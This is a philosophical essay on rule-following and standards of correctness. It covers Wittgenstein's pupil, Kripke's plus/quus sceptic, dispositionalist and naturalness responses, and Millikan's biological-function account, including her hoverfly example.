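# Rule-Following and Standards of Correctness: What Makes One Continuation Right, and Whether a Machine Can Aim at It

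## Following a rule and merely fitting one

The problem of rule-following in philosophy is what it is to act on a rule, and what makes some ways of acting on it right and others wrong. For example, someone who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 takes 10 to be the number that belongs there, and would take 11 to be a mistake. A standard of correctness is whatever makes some responses right and others mistaken, rather than merely different. Words have such standards too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of someone who means blue by "blue", so that the word applies correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. An argument about how to continue a number series may therefore turn out to be an argument about whether words and thoughts have any definite content.

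Most of the modern discussion goes back to §185 of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher has trained a pupil to write out series to orders of the form "+n", and has tested him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher has him continue "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects that he was supposed to add two, but the pupil thinks he did, and may point to the series and say, "But I went on in the same way." Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000, and so on. He compares the pupil to someone who reacts to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

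The answer 1004 is correct by the rule the pupil seems to have picked up, yet almost everyone wants to call it a mistake. What makes it a wrong step in one series when it could be a correct step in another?

### A planet, a calculator and a person

Calling something a mistake implies more than that it fails to match a rule. A planet's path fits Newton's law of gravitation very closely, and astronomers use the law to predict where the planet will be next year. But when a planet departs from its predicted path, the error is the astronomers', not the planet's. When Uranus did so in the nineteenth century, astronomers looked for another planet and found Neptune. Mercury also departed from its predicted path, in this case because Newton's law itself was inaccurate.

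A pocket calculator does more than fit a rule. Its circuits carry out a procedure for adding, and that procedure explains why 125 appears when someone keys in 68 + 57. It therefore makes some sense to speak of error. If a worn contact makes the display show 115, the calculator is faulty, but by the standards of the people who designed it or rely on it. An ordinary calculator shows 115 in just the way it shows 125. Wittgenstein remarks (§§193–194) that people tend to speak of a machine's movements as if they were all in it from the start, and forget that the parts might bend, break off or melt. They are then treating the machine as a symbol, like a drawing from which one reads off a particular motion, and that motion is fixed in a way that the motion of an actual piece of metal never is.

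The third case is a person who is trying to follow the rule "add 2" and writes 1002 after 1000 because the rule requires it. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, contrasts this person with a parrot or a machine that makes the sounds "2, 4, 6, 8" and so on up to 1002. The sounds conform to the rule, but the parrot has no sense that 1002 is right at that point and 1004 would be wrong, and no idea that rules exist.

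This does not require much theory. Child once came across the phrase "cometh the caring people of Chicago" and knew at once that it was wrong, but only later worked out why ("cometh" is an old singular form). Likewise, a chess player need not be able to state the rules accurately, as long as she can say that a bishop may not move like that.

So three notions need separate names. Behaviour *accords* with a rule if it matches what the rule requires, whatever produced it; the planet, the calculator and the parrot all manage this. An agent *follows* a rule if the behaviour accords with it because the agent grasps the rule or the rule guides the agent. And an agent *aims at a standard* if it acts in such a way that a failure counts as a mistake for the agent itself, and not only for an observer, designer or trainer. This last is what the calculator lacks. A person who notices that she has written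 1004 will normally cross it out, and she does so because by her own lights it was the wrong number. (Crossing out cannot be the whole story. An engineer could fit the calculator with a routine that checks its results and replaces bad ones, and one could still ask whose mistakes it was catching.)

A calculator accords with the rule for addition without aiming at anything. The reverse is also possible. The pupil of §185 conscientiously tries to do what his teacher ordered, but what he writes does not accord with "add 2". His sincerity is not enough because, as Wittgenstein puts it in §202, "to think one is obeying a rule is not to obey a rule."

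### Why more examples do not settle it

The pupil does have one good point in his defence, which is that his series fits every example his teacher ever gave him. Anyone could say the same for almost any continuation of almost any series. Consider 2, 4, 6, 8 again. The obvious formula for the *n*th term is 2*n*, which makes the fifth term 10. Now consider

2*n* + *k*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)

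where *k* is any fixed number you like. For each of the first four terms one of the brackets is zero, so the whole added product vanishes and the formula yields 2, 4, 6, 8 regardless of *k*. At the fifth term the product of the brackets is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and the formula yields 10 + 24*k*. With *k* = 0 this is the familiar 10. With *k* = 1 it is 34. With *k* = 1/24 the series runs 2, 4, 6, 8, 11, 17, 29. Someone who wants the fifth term to be some other number *m* need only set *k* = (*m* − 10)/24. A longer list of examples rules out many of these formulas, but a formula with more brackets will fit the longer list just as well, so infinitely many rules always survive.

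*Kripke against Kripkenstein* (Reinikainen, 2024) connects this with questions in intelligence tests. "Continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8" has no unique answer apart from what the tester intends, because the examples alone do not make one continuation right. Still, Wittgenstein is explicit (§213) that someone can go straight on without choosing among interpretations, or even being able to doubt.

Appealing to the teacher's intention doesn't settle which continuation is right. She meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000, but she can hardly have had every step in mind, such as 1868 after 1866 or 100036 after 100034, since there are infinitely many. She will probably reply that she meant him to write the next but one number after every number, and that all the steps follow from that. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from that sentence (§186).

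She may insist that she already knew, when she gave the order, that 1002 came after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, taking it to mean something like "if someone had asked me, I should have said 1002", which he compares to "if he had fallen into the water, I should have jumped in after him" (§187). But he objects to a picture that easily accompanies the claim, in which her act of meaning the order took every step in advance (§188).

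### Rules for reading rules

The teacher cannot rule out the pupil's reading of "+2" just by explaining the order in more words. Suppose she tells him that it means "write the next but one number each time". He agrees, and says that the next but one number after 1000 is 1004. She tells him that "next but one" means leaving out exactly one number. He agrees again, because that is what he has been doing, as he understands "exactly one". Each explanation uses more words, which he has met in only finitely many cases and can take in more than one way. If he needs a second rule to interpret the first, he needs a third to interpret the second. In Wittgenstein's words (§198), any interpretation "still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

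If any action can be made to accord with a rule on some interpretation, it can also be made to conflict with the rule on another, so the words "accord" and "conflict" no longer mark any difference (§201). Appealing to intuition does not solve the problem. If an inner voice tells the pupil how to go on, he still has to know how to obey it, and the voice could also guide him wrong (§213).

Wittgenstein says that the regress rests on a misunderstanding, and that there must be "a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation", shown in what people call obeying the rule and going against it in actual cases. A traveller who has been trained to use signposts, and who lives among people who regularly use them, normally goes where a signpost points without consulting a theory of signposts. Child takes this to show that the rule does determine what to do at each step, without needing an interpretation.

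Child considers an objection to this from the philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss. Wittgenstein himself says that reasons soon give out, and that one then acts without them: "This is simply what I do" (§217). If so, it is unclear what difference remains between the person and the parrot. Child replies that the person still has reasons, even though they give out, while the parrot has none. If asked why she wrote 1002, the person can say that "add 2" requires it there, and perhaps that writing 1002 after 1000 is doing the same as before, though she cannot say why it is the same.

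The reply seems to hold up as far as it goes. It distinguishes the person from the parrot, but it also assumes that "add 2", as she understands it, requires a particular continuation after 1000. Child accepts that every account of rule-following will be circular in this way. A more stubborn critic would ask what makes that continuation the required one.

### Kripke's sceptic

The American philosopher Saul Kripke invented that critic in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Scholars dispute the book's reading of Wittgenstein. According to Claudine Verheggen, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, the first commentators rejected that reading almost unanimously, largely because Wittgenstein treats the paradox as the product of a mistake. Philosophers have nonetheless continued to discuss the argument in its own right.

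Suppose Jones has never added numbers as large as 57. (He has done only finitely many sums, so some such limit exists, and 57 keeps the example small.) Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two ways in which this answer seems correct. It is correct arithmetically because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. It is also correct "metalinguistically" because Jones uses "+" for addition, so the sum is what he was asked for.

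Now the sceptic arrives, and leaves the arithmetic alone. He suggests that in the past Jones used "+" for a different function, *quus*, which Kripke defines like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

Plus and quus give the same result for every sum Jones has done. If he has always meant quus by "+", he should answer 5 to keep using the sign as he has before. The sceptic agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but he argues that if it is false, something must make it false, and he asks what that is.

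Jones's past answers will not do, because they fit both functions. He did not tell himself in advance that 68 + 57 was to come out as 125, since he had never considered the case. He might say that he learned a procedure and not a list of answers: count out one heap, count out another, push them together and count the lot. Kripke's response, which the lecture notes *Skepticism About Meaning 2* quote, is that Jones has applied "count" to only finitely many heaps as well. Perhaps by "count" he meant *quount*, where to quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way unless it came from joining two heaps of which one had 57 or more items, in which case the answer is 5. This is the regress of interpretations again, now one level down. (Kripke makes the point in passing. Jody Azzouni later built a version of the whole puzzle on counting objects, which is how children first learn to use numbers.)

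The sceptic's argument also applies to words outside arithmetic. Verheggen repeats Kripke's example of "table", by which a speaker might have meant *tabair*, a word for anything that is a table not at the base of the Eiffel Tower, or a chair that is there. The sceptic has to start by asking what Jones meant in the past, because the two of them can talk only if neither questions what their words mean now. But if nothing in Jones's life up to yesterday made it the case that he meant plus, nothing today does so either. The conclusion is that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke calls this "insane and intolerable", and then offers, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a way of making sense of talk about meaning that appeals to a community of speakers.

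The sceptic is asking whether any fact made Jones mean plus by "+", not whether Jones can remember it. A man who cannot remember whether he locked his door lacks evidence, but the door is still either locked or not. The sceptic lets Jones have all the evidence. Alexander Miller, in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and Kripke's Causal-Historical Picture of Reference*, describes this concession as unlimited, omniscient access to the facts about how Jones and the people around him have behaved and are disposed to behave, and to everything that has ever gone on in Jones's mind. If even with this access nobody can point to what made "+" mean plus, the sceptic concludes that nothing did, and so there was nothing for Jones to remember or forget.

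The philosopher Hannah Ginsborg disagrees in part with this standard reading. According to Verheggen, Ginsborg thinks the argument depends on whether Jones can know that 125 fits his earlier uses of "+", while Miller holds that such questions about knowledge are a dramatic device for reaching a conclusion about the facts.

### What an answer would have to do

Kripke sets two conditions on anything Jones might offer in reply. The first, the *extensionality condition*, is that whatever makes it the case that Jones means plus must determine the right answer in every case, including cases he will never meet. It must give 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, 125 for 68 + 57, and so on without end, regardless of any mistakes he would make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the idea behind this condition as uncontroversial, and it is hard to see how anyone could reject it outright, because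 a word that applied no more correctly to one thing than to another would have no meaning.

The second, the *normativity condition*, is that the same fact must show why 125 is the answer Jones should give, and not just the one he will give. Suppose a neurologist found a brain state that guaranteed Jones would write down the sum of any two numbers, however large. That state would single out addition, but one could still ask why he ought to give those answers, given what he meant. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret this condition. Some take Kripke to be saying that meaning places speakers under obligations, a claim that is itself disputed. Martin Kusch's reading is closer to everyday talk of having a reason. He takes the condition to require that Jones's state of meaning plus guide him to his answer and be something he can cite to justify it.

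Kripke goes through a long series of candidates on the sceptic's behalf, and rejects them all for failing one condition or both. They include:

- what Jones has said and done in the past;
- a general instruction he once gave himself, such as the one about counting heaps;
- his disposition to respond with the sum, a disposition being a tendency to react in a certain way if certain conditions arise, as salt tends to dissolve in water;
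- his being, or containing, a machine whose workings embody addition;
- the fact that "Jones means plus" is a simpler hypothesis than "Jones means quus";
- a special experience of meaning plus, which he knows by introspection;
- a mental image that goes with the sign;
- a basic state of meaning plus, which is not a sensation and which nobody can explain in other terms;
- his grasp of an abstract object, such as what the logician Gottlob Frege called a sense, which itself singles out addition.

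Later discussion has focused mostly on two of these: the basic state that resists further explanation, and the disposition to respond with the sum.

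## Correctness fixed by the rule-follower's dispositions

Jones had never added 68 and 57 before the sceptic posed the sum, but he would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Perhaps his disposition to respond with the sum made it true that he meant plus. His past answers cover only finitely many sums, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object can have a disposition without ever showing it. For example, a lump of salt that never gets wet is still soluble.

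Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, argues against this view but illustrates its appeal. ("Kripkenstein" is a nickname for the source of the sceptic's arguments, which Kripke attributes to Wittgenstein without fully endorsing.) Suppose people use the word "karatakai" for the colour of a certain fruit when it is ripe, and then come across a shade that none of them has seen before. Their past uses do not settle whether the word applies to it. But they were already disposed either to call that shade karatakai or to refuse to, and it is natural to think that this disposition settles whether the word applies.

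Dispositions also explain behaviour, as an investor's aversion to risk can explain why she turned down a particular investment. They are not mysterious, since they depend on what happens in people's brains. If they fix what words mean, someone who knew enough about speakers' brains and past usage could in principle work out the meanings. The view even rules out that Jones means quus as Kripke first defined it, because someone who meant quus would be inclined to answer 5 to 68 + 57, and Jones is not.

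### What the theory claims

Boghossian (2015), in *Is (Determinate) Meaning a Naturalistic Phenomenon?*, sets out the basic theory that Kripke attacks. Slightly simplified, it runs like this:

Necessarily, S means plus by "+" if and only if, for any two numbers, S is disposed to reply with the numeral for their sum when asked about them using "+".

The formula for quus replaces "sum" with "quum", the value that quus gives. The formula for plus mentions sums only so that the theorist can describe S's answers. It should not mention what S means or intends, because the aim is to explain meaning without presupposing it.

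Boghossian distinguishes several claims a dispositionalist might make. The strongest is that "Jones means plus" means the same as "Jones has the relevant disposition." A weaker claim is that meaning plus is the same thing as having that disposition, as water is H2O, though nobody could learn this from the words alone. A still weaker claim is that two people can't differ in what they mean unless they differ in some disposition. Boghossian thinks a version of Kripke's argument undermines all of these claims.

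The basic theory ties meaning to a demanding condition, giving the right sum every time. According to *Horwich on meaning and use* (Katzav 2004), Paul Horwich ties it to something simpler, a disposition to accept certain sentences containing the word in certain circumstances. Horwich calls this the word's "basic acceptance property" and thinks all of the word's use stems from it. For "and", it is roughly the tendency to accept "p and q" just when one accepts both p and q. Arvid Båve, in *Semantic Dispositionalism without Exceptions*, likewise replaces the requirement to give the sum of any pair of numbers with a less demanding one.

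One could try something similar for "+". Suppose Jones accepts that adding 0 to a number leaves it unchanged, and that increasing the number added by one increases the total by one. Every sum follows from these two principles, including sums he could never work out, but only given what the words in them mean. Jones has applied the word "number" in only finitely many cases, so the sceptic can ask the same question about "number" that he earlier asked about "count".

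### Numbers too large to add

Kripke's first objection to dispositionalism is that Jones's dispositions are finite, while addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers. A person who listened to one digit a second, day and night for 80 years, would hear about 2.5 billion digits, so nobody could finish hearing a problem that adds two numbers of three billion digits each. Shorter notation, such as powers of ten, helps with some of these numbers. But people have to define such notation in words that already have a meaning, and there will still be a largest number that anyone can compute with. Boghossian calls the numbers beyond that point *inaccessible*.

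Some functions agree with plus up to an inaccessibly large number and yield 5 after that. Jones's dispositions fit such a quus-like function exactly as well as they fit plus. Taken literally, the basic theory implies that nobody means plus, because nobody is disposed to give the sum of every pair of numbers. If the theory requires only the sums that Jones can manage, it does not determine whether he means plus or one of infinitely many quus-like functions.

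The obvious response is to idealise and say that Jones would give the sum if he lived long enough and had a big enough brain. Kripke replies that nobody has any idea what would happen if Jones's brain "had been stuffed with sufficient extra matter". He might go mad, or start answering by a quus-like rule. One could stipulate that the enlarged Jones carries out his present intentions regarding "+", but this assumes that those intentions concern plus, which is what the sceptic questions. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that scientists idealise all the time. That is true, but a physicist who ignores friction has a theory that predicts what happens without it, whereas a theory that predicted the enlarged Jones's answers would have to settle whether he means plus by "+".

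Simon Blackburn thinks that ordinary dispositions cover more cases than Kripke allows. A fragile glass is disposed to break in indefinitely many places, at any number of times and however it is struck in any of indefinitely many ways. It would break if struck on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. In the same way, a person's dispositions might extend to numbers too large for them to compute with. The answer that counts as theirs would be the one they would reach by repeating the procedures they are disposed to use, as many times as necessary.

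Alexander Miller and Olivia Sultanescu's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on rule-following objects to the word "procedures", because using a procedure is already following a rule, and a dispositionalist cannot assume that Jones is following one. The article also endorses Boghossian's reply, which I take to be the more serious problem for Blackburn.

We can imagine the glass breaking on Alpha Centauri without changing the glass, but to imagine Jones adding large enough numbers, we have to give him something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody concludes that Jones has the potential to become world champion. Guardo makes a similar point about a cup made of diamond. It would break if someone first gave it the microscopic structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, but that does not make it fragile now.

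The philosopher Jared Warren has since proposed a way round this that does not require a bigger brain. Jones may not be able to answer 1,091 + 2,906 immediately, but he can reach 3,997 by working through the columns. If the numbers had billions of columns, he would die before finishing. Still, for each column, he is disposed to add the two digits and any carried 1, and to write down the result. Warren says that these linked smaller dispositions give Jones a *composite* disposition to give the sum.

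Guardo finds this promising, and it seems to escape Boghossian's reply. The weak point is how the steps are linked. Jones will never put three billion steps together, so something has to make them parts of one long addition rather than parts of a procedure that gives 5 whenever there are that many columns. According to Miller and Sultanescu, Warren accepts that settling which function Jones means depends on solving the problem of error.

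### The person who never carries

Smith always forgets to carry when he adds. For 19 + 19, he adds the nines to get 18, writes down the 8, and then adds the two remaining 1s to get 2, so he answers 28. Most people would say that he is adding badly. But if he means whatever function his dispositions fit, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is the correct answer. Systematic mistakes then become impossible, because whatever Smith systematically does sets the standard for his answers.

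Warren's (2020) solution is to count only some dispositions. Jones means plus by "+" if, in nearly all normal situations, he has a stable disposition to answer with the sum. A situation is *normal* if nothing inside or outside Jones is interfering with his general cognitive functioning. For example, he is not drunk, exhausted or badly hungover, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air. His disposition is *stable* if the proportion of answers other than the sum tends towards zero as he makes more attempts.

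None of this mentions meaning. To say what counts as interference, Warren appeals to the circumstances in which people's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed, an idea he borrows from theories that explain correctness by natural function. Berg (2025) points out in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that this would explain why oxygen does not count as interfering with Jones's arithmetic, although he would answer differently without it.

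The proposal works well for occasional slips. If Jones writes 115 late at night but would write 125 when rested, and would stick to 125 on rechecking, then 115 is a mistake by a standard his own dispositions set. The proposal works less well for Smith, who forgets to carry even when rested, however often he checks. A dispositionalist could appeal to Smith's other dispositions. Perhaps, if he counted two heaps of 19 marbles together and got 38, he would say his written answer had been wrong. But then his counting and his column work fit different functions, and the dispositionalist has to explain why the counting takes priority.

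Miller and Sultanescu doubt that the proposal works even for Jones. Suppose he reliably answers with the sum in normal situations. He may mean plus and be answering correctly, or he may mean some quus-like function and be answering incorrectly. Normal conditions would have to rule out all of the infinitely many functions that differ from plus. Miller and Sultanescu do not see how a description of those conditions could do this without including the fact that Jones means plus, or at least a function with the same values, which would make the account circular.

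Warren could reply that the second possibility is not a real one. If meaning plus *consists in* having the right disposition, nobody can have that disposition and mean something else, just as no glass can contain H2O without containing water. Miller and Sultanescu seem to assume that what Jones means and how he is disposed to answer are separate facts, which Warren denies. The reply is fair, but Warren still needs reasons for identifying meaning plus with having the disposition, as chemists had reasons for identifying water with H2O.

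### Why those dispositions?

Guardo develops this demand into what he calls the Privilege Argument. Jones has many dispositions involving "+", and one of them may be to answer 5 to 68 + 57 when he is on LSD. He has that disposition even while sober, just as a person can be disposed both to say yes to a polite request and to say no to a rude one. Guardo asks why Jones's dispositions to answer when sober should set the standard, and the others count as departures from it.

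A dispositionalist cannot justify favouring the sober dispositions by saying that the sober answers are right. Those answers are right only if "+" means plus, and on Warren's theory "+" means plus only if the sober dispositions are the ones that matter. Calling the favoured conditions ideal is not enough either. If ideal conditions include a vastly enlarged brain, the actual Jones lacks the relevant disposition. If they include only a long life and unlimited paper and pencils, he has it, but people with Smith's trouble will still make their mistakes. A dispositionalist could look for conditions that avoid both results, but could not justify choosing them by saying that they make people add.

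Guardo insists that any reductive theory must meet this kind of demand. Neuroscientists who say that the neocortex stores general knowledge, such as the knowledge that elephants have trunks, can cite patients with brain damage and brain imaging results as evidence. Warren has shown at most that *if* the correct way to use a word is the way people are stably disposed to use it in normal situations, then people are not hopelessly wrong about most of their words. This result is worth having, because a theory without that consequence would be absurd, but it does not show that the condition is true.

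Berg's more technical objection concerns stability. Suppose someone repeatedly asks Jones for 68 + 57, and he says 125 every time. Define *temporal quaddition* as the rule that requires quadding on prime-numbered attempts (the second, third, fifth and so on) and adding on all the others. By this rule, Jones goes wrong on every prime-numbered attempt. But primes become rarer as numbers get larger, with 25 among the first hundred numbers and 78,498 among the first million. The proportion of his answers that are wrong by this rule therefore also tends towards zero, so the stability condition does not exclude temporal quaddition.

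One could answer that addition fits all of Jones's attempts, while temporal quaddition fits only nearly all of them. That is true of this imaginary Jones, but Warren allowed for rare attempts that don't fit the rule, because real people make them. Requiring the closest fit would add a condition that needs its own defence.

Berg's other examples depend less on the details of Warren's account. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches may consistently call both "elms", even in good light, while believing that the word applies to only one kind of tree. Most people would say that she misapplies the word to beeches. Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means *elm or beech*, and so makes no mistake. She may be disposed to defer to a botanist, but Berg replies that the standard would then come from outside her, and we would still have to explain how the botanist's community came to have it.

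Warren concedes that errors can happen even in normal situations, since "some rogue interfering factors may have slipped through the net". Berg takes this as an admission of defeat, because if dispositions in normal situations determine what Jones means, there is no standard by which his answer in a normal situation could be wrong. Berg's objection seems too quick when the error is rare, because Warren can measure the error against what Jones does in the overwhelming majority of such situations. The objection is much harder to answer when the error is the usual response, as with the elms.

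### Quaddition as an unnatural function

If Jones's dispositions are not enough to single out plus, the nature of the functions themselves might settle which one he means, as David Lewis suggested in 1983. On his view, adding large numbers really is going on in the same way as before, while quadding them is not. Jones has no intention of treating large numbers differently, so he means addition. Lewis thinks this naive answer is correct, but that philosophers have to justify it with a theory on which some properties are objectively more *natural* than others.

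Having unit charge and being spherical are highly natural properties. Adding is less natural, but quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it is defined as doing one thing *or* another depending on the size of the numbers. According to Lewis, the best interpretation of a speaker assigns her words the most natural meanings that fit how she uses them. The same principle favours green over *grue*, the property of being green before a certain time or blue after it.

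A defender of grue could say that "green" looks simple only to people who start with the word "green". *Bleen* things are blue before the chosen time and green after it. Someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define green things as grue before that time and bleen after it, which is also a disjunction. Lewis has to answer that naturalness belongs to properties, whatever words people use to define them. His account of the laws of nature also relies on naturalness, so he did not invent it to deal with Kripke.

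The proposal deals most directly with the problem of very large numbers, where plus and the quus-like functions fit Jones's use equally well. It less clearly helps with Smith, whose answers do not fit addition. Boghossian also doubts that the proposal applies to arithmetic at all, because he sees no single notion of naturalness that covers both mathematical functions and the properties that matter to physical laws. Quus-like functions may be strange, but he says they are "all perfectly good mathematical functions".

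Another objection concerns self-knowledge. Jones knows that 125 fits what he meant by "+" without inferring this from his past answers and a theory of which functions are natural. This objection is strongest against someone who offers naturalness as Jones's *evidence* for what he means. Lewis is describing what makes it true that Jones means plus, and Jones could know that he means plus without knowing what makes it true, just as people could recognise water long before anyone knew what made it water. But speakers normally have a special authority about what they mean, which nobody has about the structure of the world. If that structure helps determine what they mean, it is hard to see where their authority comes from.

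Some critics add that Lewis gives the speaker too small a role, because reality determines which function she means. Carla Merino-Rajme argues that even if naturalness did determine the right function, it would not satisfy Kripke's normativity condition.

### What Jones would say and what he should say

Kripke's third objection is that dispositions fail his normativity condition, because they concern only what Jones *will* say. If Jones meant plus and intends to keep to that meaning, he *should* answer 125, even if tiredness or the limits of his brain dispose him to say something else. In Kripke's words, "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as saying that almost all objections to dispositionalism reduce to this one.

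Boghossian doubts that meaning is normative in the strict sense. He adds that even if the *concept* of meaning were normative, meaning could still be a disposition. Similarly, a utilitarian may think that an act's goodness consists in its producing the greatest happiness, yet agree that this is not what the word "good" means.

Guardo thinks a much weaker kind of "ought" is enough to raise a problem for dispositionalists. Jones ought to answer 125 if he cares about getting arithmetic right. Dispositionalists accept this and might try to explain it in two steps, as we can with scalding water. Molecular motion explains why the water is scalding, and the fact that it is scalding, together with facts about skin, explains why nobody should put a hand in it. Likewise, Jones's dispositions would explain why "+" refers to addition, and that fact, together with his respect for mathematical truth, would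 explain why he ought to say 125.

But Guardo objects that reference is unlike heat. For "red" to refer to red things just is for it to be correct to call them red and incorrect to call anything else red, so the first step already has to explain correctness. Someone who accepts Warren's identification will say that the first step does explain it, which again raises the question of why those dispositions matter and not others.

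Boghossian prefers a different argument, about explanation. Jones might look at 68 + 57 and feel inclined to say 125, but keep quiet. That he means plus seems to explain his inclination. If meaning plus *were* the inclination to give such answers, it would have to explain itself, which nothing can do. The power of dispositions to explain behaviour, which looked like an advantage, is therefore a difficulty for identifying them with meaning.

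Horwich's version has an advantage over the basic theory here, because a disposition to accept a few simple sentences can explain a separate disposition to say 125. But Katzav argues that meanings of Horwich's kind would not explain how people use words.

A dispositional account can predict what Jones will say to sums he has never seen, and tell him apart from someone who would answer 5. It can also separate his usual answers from his late-night ones, but it has more difficulty explaining why the usual answers are the standard and the late-night ones are mistakes. Hannah Ginsborg tries to explain this by adding to the disposition a sense that each response is appropriate. In *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* (2025), Guardo instead gives up the idea that there are criteria of correctness for using words. He proposes treating meaning as agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for a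 speaker living alone, as the stability of that speaker's own, and argues that communication would still work. On this view, when Jones writes 115 late at night, he departs from what he and other people usually write, but he does not make a mistake.

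## Correctness fixed by function, and when a machine counts as malfunctioning

Guardo's conclusion would sound strange if applied to a heart. A heart that stops pumping has failed, rather than merely departed from what it and other hearts usually do, because pumping blood is what hearts are for. What something is for can also differ from what it usually does. Very few sperm reach an egg, yet reaching an egg is what a sperm's tail is for. So perhaps 115 is a mistake because Jones's ability to add is for giving sums, and 115 is not the sum.

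The American philosopher Ruth Millikan turned this idea into an answer to Kripke's sceptic. A mechanism's *proper function* is, roughly, whatever its ancestors did that explains why mechanisms of that kind still exist. Hearts make a thumping noise, but the noise does not explain why animals with hearts survived and bred, so it is not part of the heart's function. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, calls these functions biological purposes and argues that meaning to follow a rule is having a purpose of this kind. Jones need not have put the purpose into words. If he had, he would need a further purpose to take those words one way rather than another, and the regress of interpretations would start again. Millikan concludes that the most basic purposes must be unexpressed.

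### The hoverfly's rule

Males of many hoverfly species spend much of the day hovering in one spot, ready to dart after any female that passes. The biologists Collett and Land found that a male does not turn towards his target, but sets off in a straight line to intercept it. Females are all about the same size, so he first detects them at roughly the same distance, about 0.7 metres, and they cruise at about 8 metres per second. Since he also accelerates at a constant rate, the moving image on his retina is enough to determine which way he should turn:

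turn = angle of the image − (angular velocity of the image ÷ 10) ± 180°

The angle is how far the image lies from the centre of his retina. If the image is at 60° and moving at 100° per second, the formula gives 60 − 10 = 50, and subtracting 180 gives −130, a turn of 130° in the opposite direction. This turn is correct even if no hoverfly has ever been in exactly that position.

The male has an inborn mechanism that makes him turn in accordance with the formula, presumably without doing the calculation. He has it because ancestors who turned that way caught females. Millikan calls the formula his *proximal* rule, since it concerns what happens at his retina. Following it is a means of following a *distal* rule, "If you see a female, catch it", which concerns things further away.

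A male can now go wrong in several ways. If he is blind, he has no disposition to turn correctly, but his mechanism still has the function of making him do so. If he chases a pebble, he follows the proximal rule but fails at the distal one. If a gust of wind swings him to the right heading, his turn accords with the rule only by accident. Millikan counts a success as an exercise of competence only when it comes about the way the male's ancestors' successes normally did.

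A response can be wrong even if every normal member of a species makes it. Suppose that every normal male hoverfly is built with a blind spot for images moving clockwise at between 500° and 510° per second, so that he does nothing when one passes. All hoverflies would then be disposed to follow a rule with an exception for those speeds. But doing nothing at those speeds never helped a male to mate, so it is not what the mechanism is for. This kind of error, in which the usual response is wrong, caused Warren much difficulty.

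### From hoverflies to arithmetic

Nobody inherits a mechanism for responding to "+", so Millikan has to explain how a learned rule can have a biological purpose. She starts with rats. A rat that falls ill within a few hours of eating something will later refuse anything that tastes the same. If it ate soap, its inborn rule and its experience together give it the purpose of not eating what tastes like soap, even if no rat has had that purpose before.

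The acquired purpose need not benefit the rat. If the soap was harmless and the rat was ill from an infection, it still has the purpose of avoiding soap, even though this doesn't protect it from poison. The behaviour also need not be natural in the ordinary sense. A circus poodle rides its bicycle on purpose, because dogs have evolved to learn whatever gets them dinner in their surroundings, and in a circus that may be cycling.

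People have much more general ways of learning, and they can learn new ways to learn. Millikan thinks these abilities, together with ordinary lessons in arithmetic, give people the purpose of adding when they see "+". She leaves it to psychologists to explain how the lessons have this effect. Training an artificial neural network also keeps what works and discards the rest, so someone might argue that it creates functions too.

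Whether Smith, who always forgets to carry, breaks his own rule depends on how he learned to add. If his schoolbook contained only sums like 12 + 13, where there is nothing to carry, his ability to learn may have worked normally and given him the purpose of adding each column separately. His answer of 28 to 19 + 19 would then conform to the rule he had acquired but fail at whatever that rule was a means to, like the rat's refusal of harmless soap. If instead his lessons gave him the purpose of finding the total, 28 is wrong by his own rule. Millikan's theory allows for both possibilities but does not yet provide a way to tell which is true of Smith.

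She does answer people who ask how she knows that everyone doesn't mean quus. She says that if everyone did, the word "plus" would mean quus, and "we all mean plus" would be the way to say so. This is true, and it explains why nobody can catch themselves meaning the wrong thing by "plus". But it would be true whichever function people meant, so it does not help show what makes that function addition.

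### Three objections

Natural selection works only on what has happened. Suppose no male hoverfly ever met a female whose image moved clockwise at 500° to 510° per second. Millikan herself constructs a *quoverfly* rule, which fits every past success and matches the real rule except that it requires the male to do nothing at those speeds. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2011) include a more drastic version, in which the hoverfly is supposed to destroy itself at the untested speeds.

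Millikan replies that a purpose must explain past successes, not merely fit them. Her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined. The coat is also red, but its color doesn't help explain why it keeps her warm. Similarly, the exception for the untested speeds adds nothing to the explanation of how males caught females.

This is a good reply, but it requires Millikan, as she acknowledges, to assume an objective difference between natural properties and grue-like ones, as Lewis does. This assumption seems reasonable for hoverflies, because biologists need some such distinction to explain anything. It is less clear that it helps with addition, given Boghossian's doubts about naturalness in arithmetic.

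Another objection is that the same function can be described in many ways. The male hoverfly reliably darts after anything that takes up about half a degree on his retina, whether it is a female, a bird or a plane. If his purpose were to chase anything of that apparent size, chasing a pebble would be a success. Millikan replies that the male's ancestors bred only when the thing they chased was a female, so only the rule about females explains why he has the mechanism.

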